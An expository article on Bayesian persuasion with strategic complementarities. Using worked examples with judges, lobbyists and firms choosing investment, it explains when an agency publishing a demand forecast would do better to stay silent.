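# When to withhold information from people who coordinate: Bayesian persuasion with strategic complementarities

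## The problem: one sender, many receivers, and actions that reinforce each other

Bayesian persuasion is the branch of economic theory that studies influence through information alone. A sender decides in advance what receivers will learn about some unknown fact. The receivers know what the sender decided, draw the correct conclusions from what they learn, and act. The basic theory has a single receiver. Having many receivers makes the problem harder, because people often care about what the others will do as well as about what is true.

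Suppose an agency has a forecast of next year's demand and must decide whether to publish it to a few thousand firms, each choosing how much to invest. A new plant earns more when demand is high and when other firms are investing, since those firms are customers and suppliers. If the agency publishes a forecast of high demand, each firm raises its investment because of the forecast, then raises it further because every other firm has read the same forecast. A forecast of low demand reduces investment in the same way. The agency may dislike both the boom, which strains the building trade, and the slump, which puts people out of work, so it has to consider whether it would do better to publish nothing.

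The state, written θ, is the unknown fact, here the strength of demand. The agency and the firms start from a shared prior, which gives a probability for each value the state might take. In the worked examples, θ measures the departure from normal demand and has mean 0 and variance 1 unless the text gives other values. A signal is a message whose probability depends on the state. Before learning the state, the sender commits to a disclosure rule that sets the probability of each signal in each state. After seeing a signal, receivers update by Bayes's rule, weighting each state's prior probability by how likely the rule was to produce that signal in that state.

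### A prosecutor and a judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain the theory in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a courtroom example. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both mistakes. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of the investigation, but can choose how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order.

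Without an investigation, the judge always acquits, because the defendant is probably innocent. If an investigation fully reveals whether the defendant is guilty, the judge convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions by ordering a test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent then test "guilty", so a judge who sees that result knows the odds of guilt are even. At even odds the judge is indifferent, and the model assumes that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

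The judge isn't fooled, because the judge updates by Bayes's rule. The prosecutor therefore faces one restriction, that the judge's beliefs must average out to the prior. In this example, the judge thinks guilt has probability 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and probability 0 in the other 40 percent, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call such a spread of beliefs Bayes plausible and prove that a sender can produce any spread that meets the condition.

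The best disclosure rule therefore depends on the shape of the curve that relates the sender's expected payoff to the receiver's belief. If the curve is concave (it bends downwards), spreading beliefs out around the prior lowers the average payoff, so the sender should reveal nothing. If it is convex, the sender should reveal everything. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the belief reaches 0.5, so the curve is neither concave nor convex, and the best rule is partial disclosure.

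### Why information makes actions vary

A judge has two options, but a firm can invest a little more or a little less. Suppose for the moment that there is only one firm, and that its best investment, measured from its normal level, equals the state it expects. If it learns nothing, it expects θ = 0 and invests the normal amount in good years and bad. If it learns something, its investment moves with what it learned. The law of total variance says how far:

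Var(θ) = Var(E[θ | signal]) + E[Var(θ | signal)]

The left side is the variance of the state, which no disclosure rule can change. The first term on the right is the variance of the firm's expectation, which is also the variance of its investment because the firm invests what it expects. The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the signal. A signal that reduces this uncertainty therefore increases the variance of the firm's investment by the same amount.

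For a small case, let demand be either 1 or −1 with equal probability.

| What the firm learns | Investment after good news | Investment after bad news | Variance of investment | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A forecast that is right three times in four | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The state itself | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The revealed share, z, is the share of the state's variance that the signal explains (0, 0.25 and 1 in the three rows). Average investment is 0 in every row. An agency therefore cannot raise average investment by choosing what to disclose, as long as firms respond in proportion to what they expect. The same holds with many firms. *LQG Information Design* (Miyashita and Ui, 2023) builds on the fact that, in games where best responses are linear, average actions are the same under every information structure, so the sender controls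 only how much actions vary and what they vary with.

Now suppose the agency's loss is the square of the difference between investment and its normal level. Its average loss is 0 if it stays silent, 0.25 if it releases the forecast, and 1 if it discloses everything. The agency should therefore stay silent, even though there is only one firm in this example.

Most senders are less extreme, because they see some value in actions that fit the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist trying to influence a politician. The state θ is the socially best policy, a number between 0 and 1. The politician wants to match the state, so she chooses the policy equal to her expectation of θ. The lobbyist prefers the policy wθ + (1 − w)t, where t is a fixed target above 1 and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight he puts on the state. His loss is the squared distance between the actual policy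 and the one he prefers.

Expanding the square shows that information affects the lobbyist's loss in two ways. Each unit of variance in policy adds one unit to the loss, but also subtracts 2w, because policy moves with the state and the lobbyist partly wants that. The net gain from information is therefore (2w − 1) times the variance of the politician's expectation. The lobbyist should commission a fully revealing study if w is above one half and no study if w is below it. The target t does not affect this choice, because an outlandish target adds to the lobbyist's loss by an amount that no disclosure rule can reduce.

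So silence can be the best policy even when receivers do not interact. When receivers reinforce one another, the same news can move them further, and a sender who would tolerate one firm's response may not tolerate that of a whole industry.

### Receivers who respond to each other

Actions are strategic complements when a receiver's best action rises with the others' actions, and strategic substitutes when it falls. Decisions to expand are complements for firms that buy from one another, but substitutes for firms competing for the same limited pool of customers, since each has less reason to expand when its rivals do.

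Miyashita and Ui use an investment game that makes this exact. Each agent picks an investment a at a cost of a²/2. The return on each unit is the state plus β times the total investment of the agents to whom it has links. A positive β gives complements and a negative β substitutes. Setting the marginal return equal to the marginal cost, which is a, yields the best response: invest the expected state plus β times the investment one expects from the others. If everybody has a link to everybody and the state is common to all, the expected total is just the number of others times their expected average, and the rule becomes

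best action = expected state + r × expected average action

where r, the coordination weight, is β times the number of others. This is the additive form.

Much of the literature uses another rule. Miyashita and Ui (2024), in *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games*, write the general linear best response as r times the expected average action, plus s times the expected state, plus a constant. The additive form has s = 1 and no constant. The "beauty contest" that the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin introduced has s = 1 − r, again with no constant:

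best action = (1 − r) × expected state + r × expected average action

We call this the weighted-average form. It suits people who want to be close to both the truth and what others do, such as analysts who publish price targets. The additive form suits people whose returns grow when others do more.

The two rules behave differently when everyone knows the truth. Let r = 0.5, and suppose everyone knows that θ = 1 and chooses 1. Under the weighted-average form, the best reply is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so nobody wants to change their action. Under the additive form, it is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so everyone wants to do more, and each increase gives the others a reason to do more still. The increases eventually level off because r is below 1. Complementarity therefore enlarges the reaction even to perfect information in the additive form, but not in the weighted-average form, where perfectly informed receivers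 match the state. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether disclosure is dangerous comes from this difference.

It also matters who sees each signal. All receivers see a public signal and know that the others see it too. It could be, for instance, θ plus an error common to everyone. Only one receiver sees a private signal, which has its own error. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, written p_y for the public signal and p_x for each private one. A firm that reads a public forecast learns about demand and also learns what the other firms have read, which helps it guess what they will do. A private report of the same precision is less useful for predicting the other firms' actions.

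Each firm's best investment now depends on what it thinks the other firms will do, and theirs depend on what they think it will do. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium resolves this circularity. It gives each receiver a plan, with an action for every signal that might arrive, such that no receiver can gain by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) gives the order of events that most of this literature shares: the designer commits to a disclosure rule, the state is drawn at random, the signals go out, and the receivers play the equilibrium.

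The prosecutor's method works for only some problems with many receivers. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if every message is public, all receivers hold the same belief, and the sender can plot its payoff against that belief as before. The method also works, one receiver at a time, if receivers ignore each other and the sender's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each of them. It fails when the sender can send private messages and receivers care about each other's actions. A firm that puts the chance of high demand at 60 percent will invest a different amount depending on whether it thinks the other firms are well informed or guessing. Its belief about demand alone doesn't determine its action, so the sender also has to account for what each receiver believes about the others.

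### Why the sender must be able to commit

All of this assumes that the sender sticks to its rule. This assumption is especially important when the sender is silent, because receivers can ask why.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the classic argument with boxes of apples. A box holds 0 to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number and may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer assumes the lowest number consistent with any vague statement, so the seller might as well state the exact number. Economists call this unravelling, because sellers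 with full boxes label them, which makes unlabelled boxes look worse, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to label theirs, and so on down to the empty box.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can hide any of them. If the buyer must respond sensibly to every report, and so cannot resolve to ignore the salesman, full disclosure is the only possible outcome. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and notes that it requires the buyer to be able to tell that the salesman is withholding something. If the buyer cannot know whether the salesman has any data, a silent salesman may have nothing to report, and the argument no longer holds.

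The lobbyist example shows how unravelling hurts a sender who would have preferred to stay silent. Let the best policy be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let w = 0.25 and t = 1.5. Under silence, the politician chooses 0.5 and the lobbyist's average loss is 0.578. Under full disclosure, the average loss is 0.703, so the lobbyist prefers silence before learning the best policy. But a lobbyist who learns that the best policy is 1 will prove it, because doing so cuts the loss from 0.766 to 0.141. The politician therefore infers from silence that the best policy is 0, and the result is full disclosure.

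Unravelling requires a sender who is tempted to publish good news. An agency that only wants investment to stay near normal is not tempted, because publishing any forecast, good or bad, moves investment away from normal. As long as firms read silence as no news, the agency will stay silent even if it has not promised to. But if the agency also wants investment to be high, for example because a minister is facing an election, it will want to publish good forecasts, and firms will learn to worry when none appears.

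There is also less unravelling than the theory predicts. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reports that in laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. But a sender should not rely on receivers failing to notice what is withheld, especially when the receivers are firms with analysts.

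To show that commitment can be realistic, Kamenica and Gentzkow point to schools that adopt coarse grading scales, and to medical journals that refuse to publish a randomised trial unless its researchers registered it before enrolling patients. An agency whose statute fixes what it publishes and when is in a similar position. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender never gains more in any other communication game than with full commitment, so results that assume commitment give an upper limit on what a less trusted sender could achieve.

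In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) split the commitment assumption into three parts: receivers see what the sender investigates, the sender reveals everything it finds, and it cannot fake results. They keep only the last. Their sender runs as many experiments as circumstances allow, in secret, and shows whichever results it likes. It can still do as well as a fully committed sender if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a response that is bad enough for the sender, in every state, to deter deviations. But this main theorem lets the receiver believe anything after an unexpected disclosure, even something the evidence rules out. When Arieli and Stewart require beliefs to respect the evidence, they need a stronger condition. The lobbyist above does not meet it, because proof that the best policy is 1 forces the politician to choose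 1, which the lobbyist prefers to 0.5. The result therefore does not show that the lobbyist can stay silent without commitment.

The sender does worse in some other models. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who commits to one public experiment but can privately run more and pick among the results. No equilibrium gives the sender the full commitment payoff if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many private experiments the sender can run, and the sender would gain from picking among results after its ideal public experiment. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives an example close to the agency's situation. A central bank reports to a firm that is deciding how much to invest. With some probability the bank issues its official report; otherwise a political leader dictates the message, and the firm cannot tell which has happened.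 When the bank is fully credible, the leader's best rule is a report that is right three times in four, but when the leader may have dictated the message, the firm has to discount whatever it reads.

### Two different reasons for silence

Grant the agency its commitment. There are still two separate arguments for keeping the forecast back, and they call for different remedies.

The agency may withhold news because it dislikes the variation in investment that news causes. This reason is strongest for accurate news, since a better forecast moves investment more. The firms need not share the agency's dislike. In Miyashita and Ui's investment game, the firms' combined payoff rises in proportion to the variance of their actions, and under complementarity a designer who cared only about the firms would tell each of them everything. An agency that prefers silence in that game must be considering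 harm to others, such as workers who lose their jobs in a slump.

The other argument is that public information can spread error. Suppose the public forecast is noisy and each firm also knows something about demand from its own order book. Because every firm reads the forecast, it is a good guide to what other firms will do, and a firm that wants to move with the others will give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. The forecaster's mistake then affects every firm's investment, and some of what firms know from their order books goes unused. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) describes how complementarity makes actions more sensitive to public information and raises volatility, the variation of the average action. Substitutability makes actions more sensitive to private information and raises dispersion, the spread of individual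 actions around that average.

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows that this second argument depends on firms having private information from their order books. In the paper's model, more public information always raises welfare unless receivers have useful private information. The argument also depends on noise in the agency's forecast. If the forecast were perfect, every firm in the weighted-average form would match the state, and there would be no error to spread. An agency that fears error can therefore try to improve its forecast before it considers hiding it, but if an agency dislikes the variation itself, a better forecast only makes publishing less attractive.

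## Predict how strongly receivers will react

Both reasons for withholding the forecast depend on how strongly firms would react to it. The strength of their reaction depends on the coordination weight r, the best-response rule they follow, and what they already know.

### When the forecast is all that firms know

Suppose first that firms have no order books to consult. They all read the same forecast, so they all expect the same state, and each knows that the others do too.

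Let the forecast lead every firm to expect θ = 1, and let r = 0.5 in the additive form. As before, if the others all invest 1, a firm's best reply is 1.5. If they all invest 1.5, its best reply is 1.75, and after that 1.875. Each round adds half as much as the round before, and the total approaches 2. For any r between 0 and 1, the rounds add up to

action = expected state × (1 + r + r² + r³ + ...) = expected state / (1 − r)

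A firm can work through these rounds in its head before it orders any machines. A quicker way to get the same answer is to use the fact that every firm invests the same amount, a, in equilibrium. This means a must equal the expected state plus r × a, and solving for a gives the expected state divided by 1 − r.

In the weighted-average form, each round starts from only (1 − r) times the expected state. The sum is therefore (1 − r) × 1/(1 − r) = 1 times the expected state, whatever r is. For example, Morris and Shin's receivers all choose y when their only information is a public signal y.

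| r | Multiplier, additive form | Variance of the average action if the sender reveals the state, additive form | Multiplier, weighted-average form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 16 | 1 |

The variance of average investment grows with the square of the multiplier, so it is much more sensitive to r than the multiplier is. For example, a forecast that is right three times in four moved a lone firm's investment to 0.5 or −0.5. With r = 0.5 in the additive form, it moves every firm's investment to 1 or −1. The variance of average investment is then 1, as high as a lone firm's would be if it knew the state exactly.

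### Which situations have a multiplier

In the general linear rule, s is the weight on the expected state, which Bergemann and Morris (2013) call the receiver's informational sensitivity in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*. With common information, each receiver's action changes by s/(1 − r) for each unit change in the expected state. To predict the reaction, the sender has to know both r and s, and whether s stays the same when r rises.

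The weight a receiver puts on the expected state stays the same when other people's actions bring an extra return on top of what the state provides, as they do for the firms in the opening example. Price competition works similarly. *Characterizing Social Value of Information* (Ui and Yoshizawa, 2013) studies a large market where each firm sells the state θ minus its own price plus ρ times the average price, and producing q units costs cq². If c = 1 and ρ = 0.8, a firm's best price is 0.75 times the expected state plus 0.6 times the expected average price. The multiplier is 0.75/(1 − 0.6), or 1.875. It would be 0.75 if rivals' prices had no effect on a firm's sales.

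Competition in quantities has the opposite effect. In Miyashita and Ui's version, the market price is θ minus γ times average output, which makes r equal to −γ. Each firm holds back because it expects the others to produce more. If γ = 1, good news about demand raises output by only half as much as it would if firms ignored each other.

The weighted-average form fits situations where giving more weight to others' actions means giving less to the state, as it does for analysts setting price targets. Morris and Shin also find this form in the "island economy" of the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas, where each island sets a price without seeing the prices elsewhere. Supply on an island rises with the gap between its own price and the expected average price, with slope b. Demand rises with the gap between the expected money supply and the island's price, with slope c. Setting supply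 equal to demand makes the local price a weighted average of the expected money supply and the expected average price, with weight r = b/(b + c) on the expected average price. If everyone knows the money supply, every price equals it.

You can't reliably tell the multiplier from the kind of activity being modeled. Angeletos and Pavan also have an investment example, but they set the return on investment to (1 − a)θ + aK, where K is average investment and a is the strength of the complementarity. Raising a makes demand or productivity matter less to the investor, and firms that know θ invest exactly θ. A better test is to ask what a firm would do if it knew the state and all the other firms had already matched the state. The multiplier is 1 if the firm would match it too, and above 1 if the firm would go further.

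Any game of the additive form can also be written as a weighted average, as Angeletos and Pavan do for the whole linear class. Each receiver's action is then (1 − r) times the action it expects everyone would take under full information, plus r times the expected average action. In the additive form, the full-information action, or target, is θ/(1 − r), which includes the multiplier 1/(1 − r). Treating the target as θ would mistakenly drop that multiplier.

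Confusing the two forms can reverse the advice to the sender. Suppose the agency would like average investment to be 0.8 when the state is 1 and −0.8 when it is −1. If the agency stays silent, investment stays at 0 and misses the target by 0.8. In the weighted-average form, revealing the state moves investment to 1 or −1, which misses by only 0.2, so the agency should publish. In the additive form with r = 0.5, revealing the state moves investment to 2 or −2, which misses by 1.2, so silence is better. An economist who took r = 0.5 from the additive form but assumed that perfectly informed people match the state, as they do in the weighted-average form, would wrongly recommend publishing.

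### When each firm also has its own information

Each firm now also has an order book, which gives it a private signal x, with precision p_x, in addition to the public signal y, with precision p_y. Following Morris and Shin, we assume for the moment a flat prior, which treats every value of θ as equally likely beforehand, so firms learn about θ only from the two signals. All errors are normally distributed and independent.

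A firm that only wanted to estimate θ would weight each signal by its precision. The Bayesian weight on the public signal is b = p_y/(p_y + p_x), which is 1/2 when the signals are equally precise.

To find the equilibrium in the weighted-average form, guess that every firm puts some weight g on y and 1 − g on x, then look for a g that is consistent with itself. This is the method of matching coefficients:

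1. Private errors cancel out across many firms, so the average action is gy + (1 − g)θ.
2. A firm knows y but has to estimate θ, so it expects the average action to be gy + (1 − g) × its estimate of θ.
3. Its best response is (1 − r) × its estimate of θ, plus r × that expected average. Collecting terms gives (1 − rg) × its estimate of θ, plus rgy.
4. Its estimate of θ is by + (1 − b)x, so the total weight it puts on y is b + rg(1 − b).
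5. In equilibrium this must equal the g we started with. Solving g = b + rg(1 − b) gives

g = p_y / (p_y + (1 − r)p_x)

With equal precisions and r = 0.5, the weight on the public signal is 1/1.5 = 2/3. The firm knows exactly how accurate both signals are, but it treats its own order book as if it were half as precise as it is, because y helps it predict the other firms much more than x does.

The fourth step also shows how the firms' reasoning proceeds in rounds. If every firm starts by giving the forecast the Bayesian weight of 0.5, the best reply is a weight of 0.625. The best reply to that is 0.656, then 0.664, and so on toward 2/3. The weight rises because a firm that expects the others to rely more on the forecast has more reason to rely on it too.

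In the additive form, the firm multiplies both weights by 1/(1 − r), which leaves their ratio unchanged. With r = 0.5 and equal precisions, it invests 4/3 of the public signal plus 2/3 of its private one. Ui and Yoshizawa show that the ratio of the private signal's weight to the public signal's weight is always (1 − r)p_x/p_y, even when the number of players is finite and the prior is not flat. If actions are substitutes, r is negative, and the private signal gets more weight than its precision alone would give it. With r = −1 and equal precisions, the public signal gets a third of the total weight.

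### Guesses about other people's guesses

Morris and Shin derive the same weights in another way that explains more clearly why public news gets extra weight. Suppose the public forecast is 0 and one firm's private signal is 8, with equal precisions. The firm estimates θ at 4. It expects the other firms' private signals to average 4, but it knows they have also seen the forecast of 0, so it guesses that their average estimate is 2. Its guess about their average guess of everyone's estimate is 1, and at the next level the guess is 0.5. Each of these guesses, which economists call higher-order expectations, is half as far from the public forecast as the one before, because every firm has seen the forecast but only this firm has seen its private signal.

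A firm with r = 0.5 in the weighted-average form uses the whole chain. It puts weight 0.5 on its own estimate, 0.25 on its guess about others' estimates, 0.125 on the next guess, and so on:

0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 1 + ... = 2.67

That is one third of 8, which matches the weight of 1/3 on the private signal. A higher r shifts weight to guesses further down the chain, which consist almost entirely of public news.

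The firm's guess about the average estimate differs from its own estimate because firms have different information. If the two were equal, every number in the chain would be 4 and the firm would invest 4. A single person's guess about their own later estimate does equal their current one, since nobody expects to change their own mind in a particular direction. Morris and Shin note that the convergence to public information does not require normal errors or a flat prior.

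A receiver's reaction to a public signal also depends on how much others want to coordinate. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) models agents who differ in how much they care about matching their neighbours. An agent responds more to the public signal when its own coordination motive is stronger, and also when its neighbours or their neighbours have stronger motives. A firm with little interest in what the industry does may still follow the forecast closely if its main customers do.

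### What a higher coordination weight does to volatility and dispersion

In the weighted-average form, a higher r raises volatility and lowers dispersion, because firms shift weight from their private signals to the public one. Angeletos and Pavan prove both effects for a fixed full-information action. In the additive form, a higher r also enlarges the full-information action, so dispersion can rise. The next table sets both precisions to 1 and keeps the flat prior. Volatility here means only the variance that the public error causes.

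| r | Share of weight on the public signal | Volatility, weighted-average | Dispersion, weighted-average | Volatility, additive | Dispersion, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 10.24 | 0.64 |

In the additive form, firms put less weight on their order books relative to the forecast, but they respond more strongly to both. The second effect is larger, so the agency would see more disagreement between firms as well as larger common swings.

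A prior with mean 0 and variance 1 also affects how firms react, because they all share it. With r = 0.5 and both signals of precision 1, a firm in the weighted-average form puts a weight of 0.4 on the public signal, 0.2 on its private signal and 0.4 on the prior mean of 0. With r = 0, each would get a third. Coordination therefore keeps firms closer to normal investment, and the total variance of average investment falls slightly, from 0.56 to 0.52. But the mean squared gap between average investment and the state rises from 0.22 to 0.32. Coordination is thus worse for a sender who wants investment to match the state, and slightly better for one who wants it to vary less. In the additive form, coordination raises the total variance from 0.56 to 2.08, so it is much worse for a sender who wants less variation.

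Bergemann and Morris find that a more precise public signal greatly increases the correlation between different receivers' actions, but only modestly increases their correlation with the state. A more precise private signal ties each receiver's action more closely to the state. It also makes receivers' actions less correlated with each other, unless the signal is already very precise. Whether the reaction harms the receivers depends on how much coordination is worth to them as a group.

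### Is there only one equilibrium?

Matching coefficients finds an equilibrium in which actions are linear in the signals. It can't rule out a second equilibrium in which they are nonlinear, so a sender might predict one reaction and get another.

Morris and Shin tried to rule this out by repeatedly substituting the best-response rule into itself. After t substitutions, the average action equals the first t terms of the chain of expectations plus a remainder, which is r^t times a t-th-order expectation of the average action. They assumed that the remainder goes to zero. Although r^t does shrink to zero, the expectation it multiplies might grow just as fast, because actions are unbounded. Angeletos and Pavan pointed out this gap and suggested putting bounds on actions. Miyashita and Ui observe that such bounds don't fit the model, because normally distributed signals are unbounded, and so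 are actions that are linear in them.

Ui and Yoshizawa (2013) made the repair in *Radner's Theorem on Teams and Games with a Continuum of Players*, using a theorem that Roy Radner proved in 1962 about teams, which are groups whose members all share one payoff. If that payoff is strictly concave in everyone's actions, it has a single peak, and the team has only one equilibrium. The result extends to firms with different profits, which are not a team, because their symmetric linear game has the same best responses as a suitably chosen team, and so the same equilibria. Morris and Shin's formula therefore describes the only equilibrium. Miyashita and Ui later proved uniqueness for every r below 1 under any information structure, whether or not the signals are normal, subject to technical conditions.

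*Bayesian Nash Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities* (Ui, 2015) shows that a game with quadratic payoffs has exactly one equilibrium if its matrix of interactions is positive definite, even when one player influences another more than the reverse. For two firms following the additive rule, this condition holds when the average of their response slopes is between −1 and 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If one firm has a slope of 3 and the other ignores its rival, the average is 1.5, but there is still only one equilibrium because the second firm's choice determines the first's.

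### What goes wrong as r approaches 1

Under the weighted-average rule at r = 1, each firm does whatever it expects the others to do. Any common level of investment is then an equilibrium, and demand doesn't affect which one occurs. The additive rule has no solution at r = 1 if firms expect a state other than 0, because each would want to exceed the average by the same amount.

When r is above 1, the formula still gives an answer, but a misleading one. Let r = 1.5 in the additive form, let everyone know that θ = 1, and suppose capacity limits keep investment between −10 and 10. The formula gives 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2, so good news would reduce investment. This is an equilibrium, because the best reply to −2 is 1 − 3 = −2. But everyone investing 10 is also an equilibrium, and so is everyone investing −10. The equilibrium at −2 is also unstable. If average investment rises to −1.9, the best reply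 is −1.85, and each later round of replies moves further from −2. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Supplement to Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, restrict their analysis to r below 1 for these reasons. They add that removing the limits on actions eliminates the extreme equilibria mathematically but doesn't make the remaining one more believable.

Problems arise before r reaches 1. In the additive form, the multiplier rises from 5 at r = 0.8 to 10 at r = 0.9 and 20 at r = 0.95. The prediction also relies on longer chains of reasoning. The first five terms of the series 1 + r + r² + ... account for 97 percent of the full reaction at r = 0.5, but only 41 percent at r = 0.9. In the weighted-average form, the multiplier stays at 1, but the weight on the public signal approaches 1 as r does, so firms end up ignoring their order books, however accurate they are.

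More connections between firms can raise r even if no single connection gets stronger, because r is the effect of one firm on another times the number of other firms. Suppose one more unit of investment by any firm raises every other firm's best investment by 0.01. Then r is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2 in an industry of 51 firms, but r is 0.9 and the multiplier is 10 if there are 91. A sender in such an industry can't sensibly rely on a single estimate of r. If the agency knows only that r lies between 0.8 and 0.9, revealing the state could make the variance of average investment anywhere from 25 to 100 times that of a firm acting alone.

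## Test whether a public announcement serves the sender

Once the agency can predict how firms will react to a forecast, it can decide whether it wants that reaction. This is easiest when firms have no order books and follow the additive form, and the agency must tell everyone the same thing. The agency can then publish the state, publish a rough or noisy version of it, or stay silent.

### The test

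Suppose the agency likes investment to rise and fall with demand but dislikes swings in investment for their own sake. We can write its aim as

w × covariance of actions with the state − c × variance of actions

where w is the value of the match and c is the cost of the swings. The lobbyist who wanted policy to follow the facts only partway had an aim of this kind. His w was twice the weight he put on the state, and his c was 1.

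To turn this aim into a test, we need the covariance and the variance that a public signal produces.

1. Every firm reads the same signal and invests the expected state times the multiplier, 1/(1 − r).
2. The state has variance 1, so the variance of the expected state is the revealed share, z. The variance of investment is therefore z/(1 − r)².
3. The state equals the expected state plus an error that is uncorrelated with it. The covariance between the expected state and the state is therefore also z, and the covariance between investment and the state is z/(1 − r).
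4. The agency's payoff is wz/(1 − r) − cz/(1 − r)², which equals

z[w(1 − r) − c]/(1 − r)²

Silence means z = 0 and a payoff of 0. The agency wants z as large as possible if the bracket is positive, and z = 0 if the bracket is negative. For a positive w, it therefore discloses everything if r is below 1 − c/w and nothing if r is above it. At this threshold, every public announcement is as good as silence.

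The multiplier scales the covariance proportionally but the variance by its square. A sender with a positive c therefore prefers silence once the multiplier exceeds w/c. If c is a quarter of w, the threshold is r = 0.75. If c equals w, the threshold is r = 0, so any complementarity makes silence better. If c is twice w, the threshold is r = −1, and the agency should publish only if firms are such strong substitutes that they react less than half as much as a lone firm would.

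Miyashita and Ui derive an equivalent formula for a sender who cares separately about the variance of each firm's investment and the covariance between firms. These are the same number when everyone acts on the same signal, so both belong in c. The state can have any distribution with a finite variance. (Their text describes z as the variance that remains after the signal, but their formula needs the variance that the signal explains.)

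### Finding w and c

The threshold is easy to misuse if c depends on r. In the investment game, a firm earns (θ + r × average investment) times its own investment a, minus a²/2. Under a public signal, the part of its expected profit that disclosure can change is Cov(a, θ) − (0.5 − r)Var(a). An agency that cares only about profits therefore has w = 1 and c = 0.5 − r. The bracket becomes (1 − r) − (0.5 − r) = 0.5, which is positive for every r, so the agency should publish.

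Now suppose swings in investment also hurt workers, by h per unit of variance, and the agency counts this harm. Then c = 0.5 − r + h and the bracket is 0.5 − h. The agency should publish if h is below 0.5 and stay silent if it is above. The choice does not depend on r, because stronger coordination increases the firms' gain and the workers' loss by the same factor. An agency that estimated c once and then held it fixed as r rose would wrongly conclude that stronger coordination had made silence the better choice.

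The best disclosure policy also depends on what people are uncertain about. Ui (2020), in a working paper also titled *LQG Information Design*, compares two games in which people contribute to a public good and the designer wants the highest total payoff. In one game, contributors are unsure of their own costs, and the output of the good depends only on contributions, with diminishing returns. A contributor who learns that costs are high contributes less, ignoring what everyone else loses. With three or more contributors, disclosing nothing is best. In the other game, contributors know their costs but not how productive their contributions will be. Everyone benefits when contributions respond to information about productivity, and full disclosure is best.

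### Why a vaguer announcement doesn't help

A less precise forecast can bring the average reaction down to the level the agency wants, but that doesn't show that the forecast serves the agency. Let r = 0.75, so that the multiplier is 4, and suppose the agency wants investment to equal the state. If it publishes the state, investment is four times as large as the agency wants. If it publishes a noisy forecast with z = 0.25, investment rises by one unit, on average, for each unit rise in the state.

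But firms still invest four times whatever the forecast leads them to expect. Noise makes them expect smaller departures from normal demand without changing that multiple, and they now also react fourfold to the forecast's errors. The average squared gap between investment and the state is 3 with this forecast, which is better than the 9 under full disclosure but worse than the 1 under silence.

Each additional unit of z adds 1/(1 − r) to the covariance and 1/(1 − r)² to the variance, at every level of z. The agency's payoff is therefore linear in z, so it is highest when the announcement reveals either everything or nothing. A noisy announcement gives an intermediate z and can't do better than the better of those two options.

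The same reasoning covers coarse announcements. If demand is normally distributed and the agency reveals only whether demand is above or below its usual level, z is 2/π, or about 0.64, so the agency gets 64 percent of the gain or harm from full disclosure. If the agency's forecast can explain at most 40 percent of the variance in demand, z can't exceed 0.4, but the agency should still publish either the whole forecast or none of it.

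### A sender who wants actions to match the state

Take an agency that wants to minimise the expected squared gap between investment and the state. Expanding the square gives

expected (action − state)² = variance of actions − 2 × covariance + 1

so w = 2, c = 1 and the threshold is r = 0.5. The final 1 is the variance of the state, which is also the cost of silence, because investment then stays at 0 while the state varies. Under full disclosure, investment is θ/(1 − r), the gap is rθ/(1 − r), and the cost is r²/(1 − r)².

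| r | Silence | Half revealed (z = 0.5), additive form | Full disclosure, additive form | Full disclosure, weighted-average form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

At r = 0.5, firms invest twice the state, so they overshoot it by as much as they would undershoot it if they knew nothing. When r is above 0.5, the agency does better if firms know nothing, even though it only wants their investment to match the state.

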